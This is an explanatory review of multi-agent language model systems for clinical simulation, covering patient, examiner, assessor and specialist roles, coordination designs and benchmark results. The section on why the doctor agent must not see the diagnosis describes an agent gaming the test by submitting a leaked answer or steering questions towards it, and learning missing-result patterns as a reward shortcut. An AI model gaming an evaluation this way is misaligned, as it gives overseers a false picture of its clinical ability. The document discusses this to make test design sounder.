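# Multi-agent language model systems for clinical interaction: specialist, patient and assessor roles

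## The roles in a multi-agent clinical system

A multi-agent clinical system is software that divides medical work among several language model agents, each with its own instructions and its own share of the facts about a patient. One agent may take the history, another may comment as a cardiologist, and a third may play the patient so that the others have someone to question. *Agentic AI in medicine* (Fan, Tong and colleagues, 2026) dates the first wave of medical agents to 2024. Its review of the literature up to July 2026 found 557 studies of medical agents working alone or in teams. Most of their evidence comes from public question sets, simulated settings, old hospital records and small expert evaluations.

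### What makes a language model an agent

A language model takes in text and returns text. Given a sentence about a man with chest pain, it returns a likely diagnosis and stops. *LLM-based Agentic Reasoning Frameworks* (Zhao, Foo and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent as a language model placed in a loop. At each step, the model acts on its context, which is the instructions, facts and messages available to it. An action can be a stretch of reasoning, a call to an outside tool or a review of earlier steps. The program adds the result to the context, and the model acts again until a stopping condition is met. Each result can therefore change what the agent does next. For example, a clinical agent can order an ECG, read that it is unremarkable, and then ask when the pain began.

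Researchers use the word "agent" loosely, so Fan and colleagues judged each system by what it did rather than what its makers called it. A system counted if it pursued a goal over several steps and had at least one working mechanism such as planning, tool use, memory or collaboration. Ardic (2026), in *Clinical AI agents*, treats memory as optional and classes human oversight as a safeguard for deployment rather than an ability of the agent. Having a doctor read and approve the output makes a system safer without making it more capable.

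Each agent in a team starts its loop with a context that combines the request with a description of its role. The system's design determines which of the other agents' messages it receives. A role consists of instructions, facts and a list of permitted actions.

### The five roles

The **doctor agent** questions the patient, orders tests and decides on a diagnosis or a plan. In *ClinVerse*, a simulated diagnostic environment (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), it can only question the patient, request an examination or test, or give a final diagnosis, which ends the encounter.

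The **patient agent** plays a patient from a case record and answers the doctor's questions. An unrestricted language model tends to tell the whole story at once, so designers limit what it says. The instructions in *Doctorina MedBench* (2026) require it to answer only the question asked, keep its answers short and state no facts from outside the record. They also separate the patient's manner from the medical facts, so the patient in a given case can be curt or chatty without changing the right answer. In *Collaborative Medical Triage under Uncertainty* (2025), the patient agent gives only its main complaint in the first round and reveals the rest in reply to specific questions.

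The **examiner agent** holds the results of physical examinations and tests, and releases them on request. Its names in other papers are measurement agent, gatekeeper and laboratory physician.

The **assessor agent**, often called a "judge" or "evaluator", grades a consultation or a diagnosis. The information it may use depends on what it grades. ClinVerse's judge uses fixed rules to compare the doctor agent's answer with the hidden diagnosis. In *A French OSCE Dialogue Dataset and Controllable Virtual Patient System* (2026), a language model rates from 1 to 5 how well the physician kept to the assigned role, and its instructions forbid it to penalize the physician based on hidden patient information.

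The **specialist agent** handles one part of the clinical work. Some systems define these agents by medical specialty. *MedCollab* (2026), for example, has a pool of 23 agents that represent common hospital departments. Other systems define them by function. The triage system just mentioned divides its work into reception, questioning and the choice of department. In Microsoft's MAI-DxO, one model plays five "doctors" with different jobs, such as choosing tests or arguing against the favoured diagnosis, according to 字母榜's *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026). A cardiologist agent and a lung specialist agent do the same task with a different emphasis, whereas an agent that chooses tests and an agent that ranks diagnoses do different tasks, so evidence that one kind of division helps is weak evidence that the other does.

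Many systems also need an **orchestrator**, the program or agent that decides which agent acts next and combines the outputs. It does not have to be a language model.

A single underlying model often plays every role. Liu, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Vulnerability of Multi-Agent Medical Systems to Human Interventions*, ran their patient, doctor, specialist and measurement agents on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, along with a fifth agent that injected hints. The specialist agent in such a team has the same training as the doctor agent it advises, so both share any error the model makes about, for example, troponin tests. Whatever the specialist adds must come from its instructions, from facts or tools that the doctor agent lacks, or from a second pass over the case.

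Test designers sometimes assign different models to different roles. *ClinicalMC* (2026) uses GPT-4o-mini as the patient and examiner throughout and changes only the doctor model, so that differences in scores can be attributed to the doctor model.

### Sharing the work and standing in for people

Multi-agent clinical systems divide roles for two purposes. The first is to share the work of care, with a doctor agent and several specialist agents handling a case that a single model could also handle. The second is to replace people, so that somebody can test or train a doctor without involving real patients and staff. *A Survey of Agentic Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2026) also separates the two, treating the first as collaborative decision-making and the second as simulation. Fan and colleagues found that simulation in medicine is used mostly for evaluation and training and seldom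 for decisions about actual patients.

The label "multi-agent" is misleading because papers on both kinds of system use it. ClinVerse has six roles, but only one does a doctor's work. The others play the patient (in two layers), run the laboratory, coordinate the interaction and grade the result. Its diagnostic scores therefore measure how well a single doctor agent performs, and are not evidence for or against teams of doctor agents.

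The doctor being tested or trained may also be human. *CandorMD* (2026) describes a system for clinicians to practise telling patients about a medical error. A patient agent and an evaluator agent follow the same conversation but have different information. The evaluator's assessment of the clinician's last remark is passed to the patient agent, which becomes more receptive after a good remark and may withdraw after a bad one.

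An assessor can take part in patient care or help test the system. In March 2026, The Next Web (2026) described Amazon's Health AI as having a primary agent that talks to patients, sub-agents for particular clinical workflows, and auditor agents that review the conversations as they happen. Amazon also evaluated the system on synthetic conversations before release.

The same system can be used first in simulation and then in real care. In *医生有了AI分身，看病会不一样吗*, 姚 (2026) reported in November 2026 that specialty agents in the Zijing AI Hospital, developed by a team at Tsinghua University in Beijing, practise on simulated patients until they reach a set standard, then move to real institutions. By then, tests covered nine hospitals, and nearly 200 doctors had built AI doubles of themselves. The simulated patients help train the agents but have no part in the care that follows.

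### A chest-pain consultation, turn by turn

An invented case illustrates all five roles. The record describes a 58-year-old man with NSTEMI, a type of heart attack that damages the heart muscle without producing the classic raised segment on an electrocardiogram (ECG), the tracing of the heart's electrical activity. Before the encounter begins, the program divides the record among the agents. The division below resembles the one in the *AI Hospital* simulator (Fan, Wei and colleagues, 2025), but adds a specialist.

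| Agent | Can see | Cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor | The opening complaint, the patient's answers, results it has requested, the specialist's advice | The rest of the record, the diagnosis |
| Specialist (cardiology) | The conversation and results so far | The rest of the record, the diagnosis |
| Patient | Symptoms, medical history, habits, medicines | Test results, the diagnosis |
| Examiner | Examination findings and test results | The diagnosis |
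| Assessor | The whole conversation and the whole record | Nothing, but it takes no part in the consultation |

The patient agent says he has had chest pain for two hours. The doctor agent asks what the pain feels like and whether it spreads, and he describes a pressure that spreads into his left arm. The doctor agent then asks about other symptoms, smoking and medicines, and he says that he has been sweating, that he smokes, and that he takes a tablet for high blood pressure. He does not mention that his father had a heart attack at 54, because the doctor agent does not ask about family history.

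The doctor agent now requests an ECG and a blood test for troponin, a protein that leaks from damaged heart muscle. The examiner agent returns an ECG without the raised segment and a normal troponin result. It withholds a second, clearly abnormal troponin result from three hours later because the doctor agent has not requested a repeat test.

At this point the doctor agent leans towards unstable angina, a dangerous narrowing of the heart's arteries that has not yet killed any muscle. It consults the cardiology agent, which recommends repeating the troponin test because two hours may be too early for troponin to rise. The cardiology agent also suggests asking about back pain, since a tear in the aorta can resemble a heart attack and blood thinners would make the tear far more dangerous. The doctor agent asks the patient agent, which reports no back pain. The doctor agent then requests a chest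 X-ray, which is normal, and the repeat troponin, which is high, and submits a diagnosis of NSTEMI.

The assessor agent then grades the doctor agent. ClinVerse, for example, gives each fact the patient could have told a weight of 3 if it is key, 2 if it is supporting and 1 if it is background, and excludes whatever the patient volunteered at the start. Suppose the arm pain and the sweating are key. The absence of back pain, the smoking, the tablet and the father's heart attack are supporting, and an old knee operation is background. The total is then 15 points. The doctor agent found everything except the father's heart attack and the knee operation, so it scores 12 out of 15, or 80%.

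The rules measure testing by the share of recorded laboratory and imaging results that the doctor agent obtained. The record has four results (two troponins, a kidney test and the X-ray), and the agent obtained three, or 75%. The rules also measure the share of abnormal laboratory results that the agent obtained. The second troponin was the only abnormal one, and the agent obtained it, so this share is 100%.

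The diagnosis gets two grades based on the International Classification of Diseases (ICD-10), which gives every disease a code. The coarser grade is for the right block of codes, and the finer one is for the right three-character category. NSTEMI is I21.4. A doctor agent that had skipped the repeat test and answered "unstable angina" (I20.0) would have earned only the coarser grade, because the two codes share a block (I20 to I25, diseases of narrowed heart arteries) but not a category. The rules measure how well an agent collects and uses evidence, but not whether it would have given the man aspirin or how long he waited for it.

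### Why the doctor agent must not see the diagnosis

If the program left the word "NSTEMI" in the doctor agent's context, the agent could submit it at the first turn and get full marks. It could also conduct a full consultation but steer it towards the known answer, asking about the man's arm and ordering troponin twice. This would be harder to detect, because the transcript would read like excellent reasoning. A doctor who meets him in an emergency department does not have the diagnosis, which is among the last things to enter the record. The specialist agent must not see the diagnosis either, because it could pass on anything it knows to the doctor agent.

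The diagnosis can leak to the doctor agent through the patient agent, even if the doctor agent's instructions leave it out. Designs differ in how much information they give the patient agent. ClinicalMC supplies the complaint, history and physical examination but leaves out the diagnosis and treatment plan. Doctorina MedBench supplies the complete case record and relies on instructions to control what the patient reveals. ClinVerse splits the patient into two layers. One holds only what a patient could report and speaks to the doctor agent, while the other holds the full record and responds only to requests from the laboratory. A self-check tests each reply before the doctor agent receives it.

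Chen and colleagues measured the effect of each precaution. A single patient simulator with the whole record and no self-check gave away test-related information at a rate of 87.0%. Splitting the patient in two reduced the rate to 66.0%, and the self-check alone reduced it to 67.0%. Using both reduced it to 13.5%, so even the best design still gave away some information. Instructions to withhold information are evidently not very effective when that information is in the same context. The strict version is also somewhat artificial, since many real patients know their last test results and will readily share them.

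Missing results also leak information. The invented record contains no scan of the aorta, because the doctors who treated the man never ordered one. If a doctor agent requests that scan and the examiner agent replies "not available", the doctor agent learns something about what the real doctors suspected. Some simulators reply "normal" for any test missing from the record, which has a similar effect and may also be false. The problem is worse when the scores serve as rewards in training, because an agent can then learn the pattern as a shortcut. ClinVerse uses a separate trained model to predict a plausible result for the missing test. In ClinVerse's own evaluation, that model recognised 77% of abnormal results, more than the general models in the comparison, but it will still sometimes give a sick patient a normal result.

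### Ways of coordinating the agents

With more than one agent on the doctor's side, something has to settle who speaks when. Four arrangements recur in clinical systems.

The simplest arrangement is a **fixed sequence**, in which each agent hands its work to the next. *A Multi-Agent Framework for Interpreting Multivariate Physiological Time Series* (2026) introduces its system, Vivaldi, with an older patient who arrives with breathlessness and chest pressure. A triage agent computes quick screening scores and adjusts what counts as normal for this patient. A doctor agent then forms hypotheses, specialists look for faults in the plan, calculations are run on demand, and a senior clinician agent brings the findings together. This sequence is easy to follow and audit, but a mistake at triage is passed on to the later agents.

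In **referral by a generalist**, one agent reads the case and chooses which other agents to consult. MedCollab's general practitioner agent gives each of the 23 department agents a relevance score between 0 and 1 and recruits the top five. It also adds pathology, laboratory or radiology agents, depending on which results the record contains. The triage agent in *Improving Clinical Diagnosis with Counterfactual Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) picks up to five specialists from a list that includes cardiologist, pharmacist and physical therapist. The choice of specialists depends on the first reading, so a generalist agent that overlooks a possible aortic problem will not recruit the cardiothoracic surgeon agent that would have considered it.

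In a **panel discussion**, specialist agents read one another's opinions and reply over several rounds. *Agents that Matter* (2026) describes one such system, MDTeamGPT, in which a primary care agent assigns the case to specialists, who discuss it using a shared pool of earlier statements. A lead physician agent sorts their statements into agreement, conflict, independent points and points that combine, and reviewer agents check the outcome for safety. Discussion can reveal disagreement, but it can also produce several versions of the same opinion, particularly when one model plays all the specialists. According to Fan and colleagues, the value of a team depends on whether the exchange adds evidence or merely repeats outputs.

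The fourth arrangement is a **hierarchy under an orchestrator**. In Aegle, a system for first outpatient consultations that Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) present in *Beyond the Individual*, the orchestrator does no medical reasoning. At each turn it reviews the conversation and the draft notes and activates the specialists that seem relevant. They work in parallel, without access to each other's proposals. An aggregator agent merges the proposals into the notes, then writes the next question to the patient. The system collects facts until it has filled every required field or the patient has said that the information is unavailable. It then freezes the notes, and the specialists propose diagnoses from them alone. The isolation and the freeze are both meant to stop an early guess from steering the questions. The drawback of the freeze is that specialists can ask further questions only during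 the first stage, and in the chest-pain case the cardiology agent's most useful contribution was a further question.

An orchestrator can be much simpler than this. *A Multi-Agent LLM Framework for Personalized Health Checkup Interpretation and Guidance* (2026) uses a classifier to identify what the user wants and a fixed table to select the agents. These agents run in parallel, and another agent then combines their answers. Any form of central control creates a bottleneck and a single point of failure, as Zhao and colleagues note of agent systems in general. Some designs also combine arrangements. MDTeamGPT, for example, begins with a referral and ends with a supervisor's summary.

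### Standardised patients and the OSCE

The simulation roles are older than language models. In 1963 the neurologist Howard Barrows, at the University of Southern California, began training healthy people to act out neurological cases, and the following year he and Stephen Abrahamson described the method as "the programmed patient". They wanted a fair way to examine students. Real patients tire, recover, and change their stories from one student to the next, whereas a trained actor can present the same case all day. Medical schools came to call these actors standardised patients, and now use them as much for teaching as for examinations.

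In 1975, Ronald Harden and colleagues in Dundee applied the same principle to a whole examination, the objective structured clinical examination (OSCE). Under the older system, a candidate's mark depended a good deal on which patient and examiner they happened to get. In an OSCE, all candidates move through the same series of timed stations, where they may take a history or interpret a test result, and examiners mark everyone against fixed criteria.

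The simulated encounter closely follows this arrangement. The doctor agent is the candidate, the patient agent replaces the standardised patient, the examiner agent replaces the station's results sheet, and the assessor agent holds the marking scheme. Researchers can also replace only some of the people with agents. Google's tests of AMIE, its diagnostic dialogue system, used human actors as the patients and AMIE as the candidate. *MedEasy* (2026) instead has human learners question an AI patient. One agent works out what the learner is asking for and selects the matching fact, and the patient agent then puts only that fact into a patient's words. Examination findings appear in a separate panel, much like the card at an OSCE station.

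The main attraction of replacing human patients with simulated ones is scale. *PatientHub* (2026) describes simulated patients as a scalable alternative to standardised patients for trainees, and as a test bed that avoids putting real users at risk. But the substitution removes a person who can tell when an explanation was confusing or frightening, and whether the speaker's words matched their facial expression.

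### Reliability and validity

Examiners judge a test of clinical skill by two properties, and both apply to agents. **Reliability** is the degree to which repeated measurements agree, whether one rater or several make them. If two cardiologists read the same ECG and one sees a heart attack where the other sees nothing, the reading is unreliable, and at most one of them can be right. **Validity** is the degree to which a measurement captures what it is supposed to measure. A blood pressure cuff that is too small for the patient's arm gives readings that are reliable but not valid, because they are consistently too high.

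A simulated encounter is reliable if the same doctor agent earns about the same score when it sees the same cases again. Chen and colleagues ran 100 ClinVerse cases five times for each doctor agent. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna reached the right block of diagnoses in 40.4% of cases, with a standard deviation of 1.9 percentage points between runs. The medical model HealthGPT-Pro-8B reached 24.0%, with a standard deviation of 8.3 points. A single run of HealthGPT-Pro-8B could easily land eight points away from the model's average, so a ranking based on one run per model would be unreliable.

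A score is valid here if it reflects how the agent would do with real patients. Repeat runs cannot establish that, however many there are, and a realistic patient agent is not enough by itself. In *GPAgentBench-2K* (2026), two senior physicians audited 32 simulated consultations and judged that a real patient might plausibly have said 93.8% of the patient agent's turns. Their agreement score of 0.92 shows that their judgement was reliable. The 93.8% concerns fidelity, which is how closely a patient agent matches real patients in its facts, wording and behaviour. A patient agent can sound right in every sentence and still be easier to diagnose than real patients, for instance because it answers every question clearly and never forgets when the pain began. Only a comparison with real consultations would reveal this difference.

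## Tests in simulated hospitals

A medical exam question includes every relevant fact. A simulated encounter can use the same patient and the same correct answer, but the doctor agent has to ask for the facts. Comparing a model's scores on the two tests helps separate what it knows from how well it collects information. Models usually do worse in the simulated encounter, often by a wide margin, but some of the difference comes from other changes researchers made when they switched to conversation.

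### From exam question to consultation

For *AgentClinic*, Schmidgall, Ziaei and colleagues (2026) started with MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the US Medical Licensing Examination. They used GPT-4 to sort the contents of each question into a structured file, then checked the files by hand. The patient agent receives the symptoms and medical history. An examiner agent, called the "measurement agent", receives the examination findings and test results. An assessor agent, called the "moderator", receives the correct diagnosis.

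The doctor agent receives only a one-line objective, such as evaluating a patient with chest pain, palpitations and shortness of breath. It has 20 turns, and each question or test request uses one. It then gives a diagnosis in its own words, and the moderator decides, yes or no, whether it names the correct disease.

Many exam questions cannot become consultations. For instance, a question about how a drug works at the molecular level has no patient to interview. *AutoMedic* (Oh, Park and Kim, 2025) automated the conversion and added a filter for unsuitable questions. More than 90% of MedQA questions passed the filter, but only 10% to 15% did in three of the other five question sets tested. Exam questions also omit things that any patient would know. AutoMedic fills these gaps with plausible invented details, such as a smoking habit, under an instruction not to change the correct answer,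 but it never invents test results.

Hospital records are easier to divide among agents. For the AI Hospital simulator, Fan and colleagues took 506 Chinese records from a medical website and divided each one much as in the chest-pain example.

### AI Hospital and the cost of having to ask

AI Hospital, which appeared in January 2025, was one of the first simulators of this kind. Its doctor agent had 10 turns with the patient and then wrote a report, which GPT-4 graded against the record. For comparison, the researchers also gave GPT-4 all the patient's information at once and asked for the same report.

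GPT-4 scored 58.9 out of 100 for its diagnoses when it was given all the patient information, and 29.4 when it had to ask for it. The drop was smaller when the researchers matched diseases by their ICD-10 codes, with GPT-4's F1 score falling from 46.9 to 30.3. F1 combines the share of its diagnoses that were right with the share of the right diagnoses that it gave. "Half the accuracy" therefore fits the graded scores but overstates the loss on the stricter ICD-10 measure.

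Doctors then reviewed 219 consultations in which GPT-4's diagnosis had received the lowest mark. In 99 of them, GPT-4 had failed to order a necessary test. For example, it missed one patient's gallstones because it never recommended an abdominal ultrasound. In another 52, it had not followed up a possible link between symptoms, such as a swollen foot and underlying diabetes. The remaining 68, just under a third, were errors of medical judgement, in which it had fairly complete information but still reached the wrong conclusion.

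The researchers also tried several doctor agents on the same patient. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 together scored 38.1 for diagnosis, and adding a third model, Wenxin-4, raised the score to 39.6. Each doctor agent held its own consultation, and a coordinating agent could take disputed points back to the patient and the examiner, so the pair asked more questions than GPT-4 did alone. The pair scored 78.1 for collecting symptoms, compared with 69.0 for GPT-4 alone. The design does not separate the effect of discussion on diagnosis from the effect of the additional questions.

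### How small omissions add up

Suppose that a diagnosis depends on five facts, and that the doctor agent obtains each one with probability 0.9, independently of the others. The probability that it obtains all five is

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59.

If a diagnosis depends on five facts and an agent has an independent 90% chance of finding each one, it will find all five in about 59% of encounters. If it diagnoses correctly in 90% of those encounters and in none of the others, its accuracy is 0.59 × 0.9, or about 53%. The same model would score 90% on written questions that supply all five facts.

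Real cases are usually easier than this example. Many diagnoses can still be made with one fact missing, and the chance of obtaining at least four of the five is about 92%. Doctor agents also tend to obtain or miss related facts together. An agent that suspects a heart attack will ask about arm pain, sweating and smoking, while one that suspects indigestion may ask about none of them. This makes an agent more likely to obtain all five facts, even if its success rate for each fact stays at 0.9.

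Schmidgall and colleagues read a sample of GPT-4's AgentClinic consultations to measure how many facts a doctor agent obtains. GPT-4 had extracted 67% of the relevant information in the original questions. It diagnosed about 52% of cases correctly. If every case had required five facts, each found independently at the 67% rate, it would have had all five in only 13.5% of encounters, so most cases evidently did not need every fact. GPT-4 had extracted 72% of the information in the consultations it got right and 63% in those it got wrong. This difference is in the expected direction but too small for missing facts to be the whole explanation.

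### AgentClinic's models and cases

The AgentClinic paper appeared in a journal in April 2026, but its models date from 2023 and 2024, including a GPT-4 version from June 2023. Its scores are therefore weak evidence of what the best models of December 2026 can do. But the general problem remains, as GPT-5.6-Luna's low score in the ClinVerse simulator shows.

The table gives the percentage of correct diagnoses on 215 cases from MedQA and on a second set from MIMIC-IV, a collection of anonymised hospital records.

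| Doctor model | MedQA cases | MIMIC-IV cases |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 62.1 | 42.9 |
| OpenBioLLM-70B (medical) | 58.3 | 38.1 |
| GPT-4 | 51.6 | 34.0 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 37.1 | 29.5 |
| GPT-3.5 | 36.6 | 27.5 |
| GPT-4o | 34.2 | 24.0 |
| MedLlama3-8B (medical) | 31.4 | 29.7 |
| Meditron-70B (medical) | 29.1 | 25.5 |
| PMC-Llama-7B (medical) | 23.6 | 34.3 |
| Llama 3 70B | 19.0 | 8.5 |
| Llama 2 70B | 4.5 | 13.5 |

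Three physicians took the same test under the same rules and averaged 54% on the MedQA cases. Their scores had a spread of 28.5 points, too wide to rank them above or below any of the leading models.

The worst-affected model's accuracy in the consultations was less than a tenth of its accuracy on the written questions. Scores on written MedQA only weakly predicted scores in the consultations. Differences in medical ability do not easily explain some of the results. GPT-4o scored below the older GPT-3.5, and Llama 3 scored 19.0% while OpenBioLLM-70B, a medical model built on Llama 3, scored 58.3%. A model can fail such a test because it handles the format badly, for example by reaching the last turn without naming a disease.

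The comparison with written questions also changes the answer format. MedQA is multiple choice, whereas AgentClinic's doctor agent has to name the disease unaided, so the test removed the answer options as well as adding a conversation. AutoMedic keeps the options in both versions. After the conversation, its doctor agent receives the original question and answer options without the patient description, while in the written version the same model receives them with the full description. Oh and colleagues tested nine models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, on six question sets in this way. Even with the answer options available, every model did worse after a conversation than in the written version.

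Not all of the weak results reflect poor questioning. The 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 sometimes ended consultations too early, and the medical model Med42-v2 answered its own questions without waiting for the patient. Most of the medical models did worse than general ones. Oh and colleagues suspect that training on exam questions had weakened the medical models' ability to hold a conversation.

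AutoMedic's headline accuracy score can rank a model above one that is more accurate in conversation, because it multiplies a model's accuracy in conversation by the ratio of that accuracy to its accuracy on written questions. A model with 65% in conversation and 90% on written questions scores 0.65 × 0.65/0.90, or 0.47, while a model with 60% on both scores 0.60.

Oh and colleagues also found a correlation of 0.75 between written and conversational accuracy, much higher than AgentClinic's. One reason may be that they kept the answer options. Another may be that they seem to have pooled several question sets, since the correlation of 0.94 for commercial models comes from only two models. Pooling produces a correlation even if the models hardly differ, because easy question sets raise both scores and hard ones lower both.

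### Turn limits, languages and specialties

A simulator makes it easy to change one condition and repeat the test. In AgentClinic, GPT-4's accuracy depends heavily on the turn limit, which the designers chose. The model diagnosed 52% of the MedQA cases with 20 turns, 38% with 15 and only 25% with 10, partly because it often gave no diagnosis at all. Accuracy also fell with more turns, to 48% at 25 and 43% at 30. Schmidgall and colleagues suggest that the longer transcript was harder for GPT-4 to process.

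The choice of patient model mattered less. GPT-4 as doctor scored 52% with a GPT-4 patient, 48% with a GPT-3.5 patient and 46% with a Mixtral patient. The GPT-3.5 patients more often repeated the doctor's question without adding anything. Each score has a margin of error of more than three points, so these differences may be partly due to chance.

AgentClinic also has 749 cases in seven languages: English, Chinese, Hindi, Korean, Spanish, French and Persian. GPT-4 translated the English cases and native speakers corrected them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 48.4% across the languages, more than twice GPT-4's 20.9%. GPT-4 fell from 40.2% in English to 11.2% in Chinese. GPT-3.5 scored 35.4% in Korean, almost the same as in English, but 1.9% in Persian. GPT-4o scored 3.7% in Korean. Results this erratic look more like breakdowns in the dialogue or the grading than gaps in medical knowledge, but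 they show that an English score is a poor basis for deciding to use a system in another language.

The 260 specialist cases come from MedMCQA, a set of medical entrance exam questions, and cover nine specialties, including psychiatry, ophthalmology and geriatrics. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 66.7%. GPT-4 ranged from 32.3% in emergency medicine to 68.5% in gynaecology. With about 29 cases per specialty, one case changes a score by more than three points, so small gaps between scores are unreliable.

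Another 120 cases come from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and include an image. Claude 3.5 Sonnet diagnosed 37.2% of them when it received the image at the start and 35.4% when it had to request it. Having to ask for one obvious item lowered accuracy only slightly. Accuracy drops more elsewhere in AgentClinic, in consultations where the agent has to work out what to ask for.

Other developers have since adopted the benchmark. Google's *MedGemma Technical Report* (2025) describes running its medical model on 415 of the cases, 215 from MedQA and 200 from MIMIC-IV.

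### The notebook

Schmidgall and colleagues gave the doctor agents six aids, including textbook search, web search and a notebook that persists from one patient to the next. After each case, the program compares the agent's diagnosis with the correct one. If the agent was right, it writes a short note on the reasoning that worked. For each new patient, the program retrieves notes from the most similar past cases and adds them to the agent's instructions, without changing the model itself.

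Llama 3 gained the most. Its accuracy rose from about 21.4% to 41.1%, a relative increase of 92%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o both did best with the notebook, reaching 56.1% and 43.0% respectively. GPT-3.5 became less accurate with every aid.

Much of Llama 3's gain may have come from prompting a weak performer to work more carefully, rather than from learning from experience. Llama 3 also reached 41.1% with an aid that only made it reflect on its reasoning. One of the agent's notes is a reminder that the timing and onset of symptoms can be useful, which is standard textbook advice. The notebook also depends on the program revealing whether each diagnosis was right, which clinicians often learn weeks later or never.

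### Three clinicians read the transcripts

Three clinicians rated 20 of AgentClinic's English consultations on a scale from 1 to 10. They rated realism at 6.2 for the doctor agent, 6.7 for the patient agent and 6.3 for the measurement agent, and they rated the doctor agent's empathy at 5.8. They commented that the doctor agent opened consultations badly, made basic errors and fixed on one diagnosis too early, and that the patient agent talked too much and repeated questions. They also noted that the measurement agent sometimes left values out of a blood count, so a doctor agent could order the right test and still not receive the result it needed.

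These marks are middling, and the raters were not independent, since the paper identifies them by initials that match three of its authors. Twenty transcripts and three raters are enough to find obvious faults in the simulator, but not to establish how closely it resembles a clinic.

### Photographs and temperaments in 3MDBench

AgentClinic's MedQA patients have different symptoms but behave in much the same way unless the researchers give them a bias. *3MDBench* (Sviridov, Miftakhova and colleagues, 2025) gives each patient agent one of four classical temperaments. Choleric patients are impatient and want quick results, while melancholic patients worry and ask for reassurance. Phlegmatic patients give short answers and volunteer nothing, and sanguine patients tell stories and wander off the subject.

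The benchmark simulates online consultations in which the patient supplies a photograph. It has 3,013 cases covering 34 diagnoses, mostly of the skin, eyes, mouth and throat. The researchers chose these from the most frequent diagnoses in 611,000 real telemedicine visits. The photographs come mainly from public collections, and GPT-4o-mini generated the symptoms from the photograph and the diagnosis. The patient agent, which runs on Llama 3 8B, opens with a general complaint and the photograph, and reveals other symptoms only when the doctor agent asks.

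GPT-4o-mini also played the doctor, under several conditions:

| What the doctor agent had | F1 score (%) |
|---|---|
| Photograph and general complaint, no conversation | 50.4 |
| Conversation, no photograph | 52.8 |
| Conversation and photograph | 54.2 |
| The same, with private reasoning before each reply | 56.9 |
| Photograph and all symptoms, no conversation | 66.8 |
| Conversation, photograph, private reasoning and an image classifier's top three suggestions | 70.3 |

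The first and fifth rows show the range within which questioning can help. Learning every symptom raised the doctor agent's score by 16.4 points. Talking to the patient raised it by 3.8 points, or 23% of that gain, and by 6.5 points, or 40%, with private reasoning. Two other doctor models, Llama 3.2 Vision and Qwen2-VL, scored 41.5 and 39.0 with conversation and photograph.

The patient agent may also be part of the problem. When the researchers were choosing a model for the role, GPT-4o-mini rated only 65% of Llama 3 8B's replies as direct and accurate answers to the doctor's question. They chose Llama partly because anyone can run it, so the benchmark would not depend on a commercial product.

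The image classifier brought the largest improvement. It is a conventional neural network that the researchers trained on about 2,400 other photographs from their collection. It scored 64% alone, and the combination beat either model. But a classifier generally does best on photographs like those in its training set, so the gain might be smaller with pictures from patients' phones.

The patients' temperament made no statistically significant difference to diagnosis. Conversations with phlegmatic patients were about four turns shorter, and the doctor agent rarely asked further questions to make up for their short answers. These patients also received fewer explanations and recommendations.

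An assessor agent also graded each consultation on eight criteria adapted from a form that medical schools use to observe trainees. GPT-4o-mini scored 0.99 or 1.0 out of 1 for asking about current symptoms in every condition, even though its diagnoses show that it missed many of them. The score evidently depends on whether the agent asks about symptoms and very little on which ones it finds. Private reasoning raised the diagnostic score but lowered the treatment planning score from 0.91 to 0.78, so a developer who looked at only one of these scores would misjudge the effect on the other.

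To choose the assessor model, the researchers had five employees rate a sample of consultations using the same instructions. The paper does not describe these employees as clinicians. The researchers discarded one person's ratings because they were suspiciously fast and looked random. The average agreement among the other four was 0.48 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The chosen model, LLaVA-OneVision, reached 0.43 against the human ratings, so it agreed with the raters almost as well as they agreed with one another, though their own agreement was only moderate.

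### Several courses of one hospital stay

*ClinicalMC* follows patients from admission to discharge, rather than through a single consultation. It divides each stay into "courses", each recording the patient's condition, tests and treatment at one point. Its 5,804 English cases average 5.1 courses, and its 1,275 Chinese cases average 3.4. The doctor agent first chooses a department, then orders tests, makes a diagnosis and plans treatment. At each later course it orders tests, reassesses the patient and revises the plan, and at discharge it gives a final diagnosis.

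The main results come from a static version of the test, which gives the model the correct answers from all earlier stages before each new stage. Mixtral-8x22B had the highest average over 11 measures in English, at just under 50%, and Qwen3-Next-80B had the highest in Chinese, at 48.2%. GPT-5-mini averaged 46.9% in English and 42.0% in Chinese. A single medical student who answered 100 sampled cases averaged 87.5% in English and 85.0% in Chinese.

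That gap exaggerates how often the models were clinically wrong. ClinicalMC scores a treatment plan by dividing the number of treatments that appear in both the model's plan and the record's by the number that appear in either. If the record lists four treatments and the model proposes those four and twelve more, it scores 4/16, or 25%. No model scored above 14% for the first treatment plan, and the researchers identified unnecessary tests and treatments as one of the main types of error. GPT-4o also drafted the first treatment plans used as correct answers, although clinically trained reviewers checked them.

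A dynamic version of the test, run on about 100 cases in each language, carries the model's own answers forward from each stage to the next. After a mistake, every later answer in that case counts as invalid. In English, Mixtral-8x22B's average fell from 49.8% to 36.8%, and its F1 score for the final diagnosis fell from 87.8% to 24.8%. If mistakes at different stages are independent, a model that gets each of five stages right 90% of the time completes all five without a mistake in 59% of stays.

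In Chinese, the average scores of the three models tested rose by one to four points, which the researchers attribute to shorter and simpler cases. However, they compared a small sample with the full set, and the final diagnoses got worse in Chinese too, despite the higher averages. GPT-4o-mini's score for final diagnosis fell from 28.3% to 16.0%, while its score for ordering the first tests rose from 20.7% to 51.0%.

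### What a controlled encounter can test

Simulated encounters are useful for studying how a doctor agent gathers information. Researchers can give twenty models the same patient, halve the number of questions allowed, or record which facts each model missed, which they couldn't do with sick people. Comparisons between models also seem fairly stable. When ClinicalMC replaced the model behind the patient and examiner, the ranking of the doctor models stayed largely the same.

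Success in simulated cases "does not establish clinical validity", as Zhao and colleagues write in their survey, and the scores may overstate or understate accuracy in a clinic. Simulated cases can be easier than real ones because each patient has one case file, usually with one main diagnosis and enough evidence to reach it, while real patients may have two illnesses at once or leave before their test results arrive. Simulated cases can also be harder, because a patient agent may withhold a crucial fact until asked, when a real patient might volunteer it, and a simulated laboratory may leave out half of a blood count.

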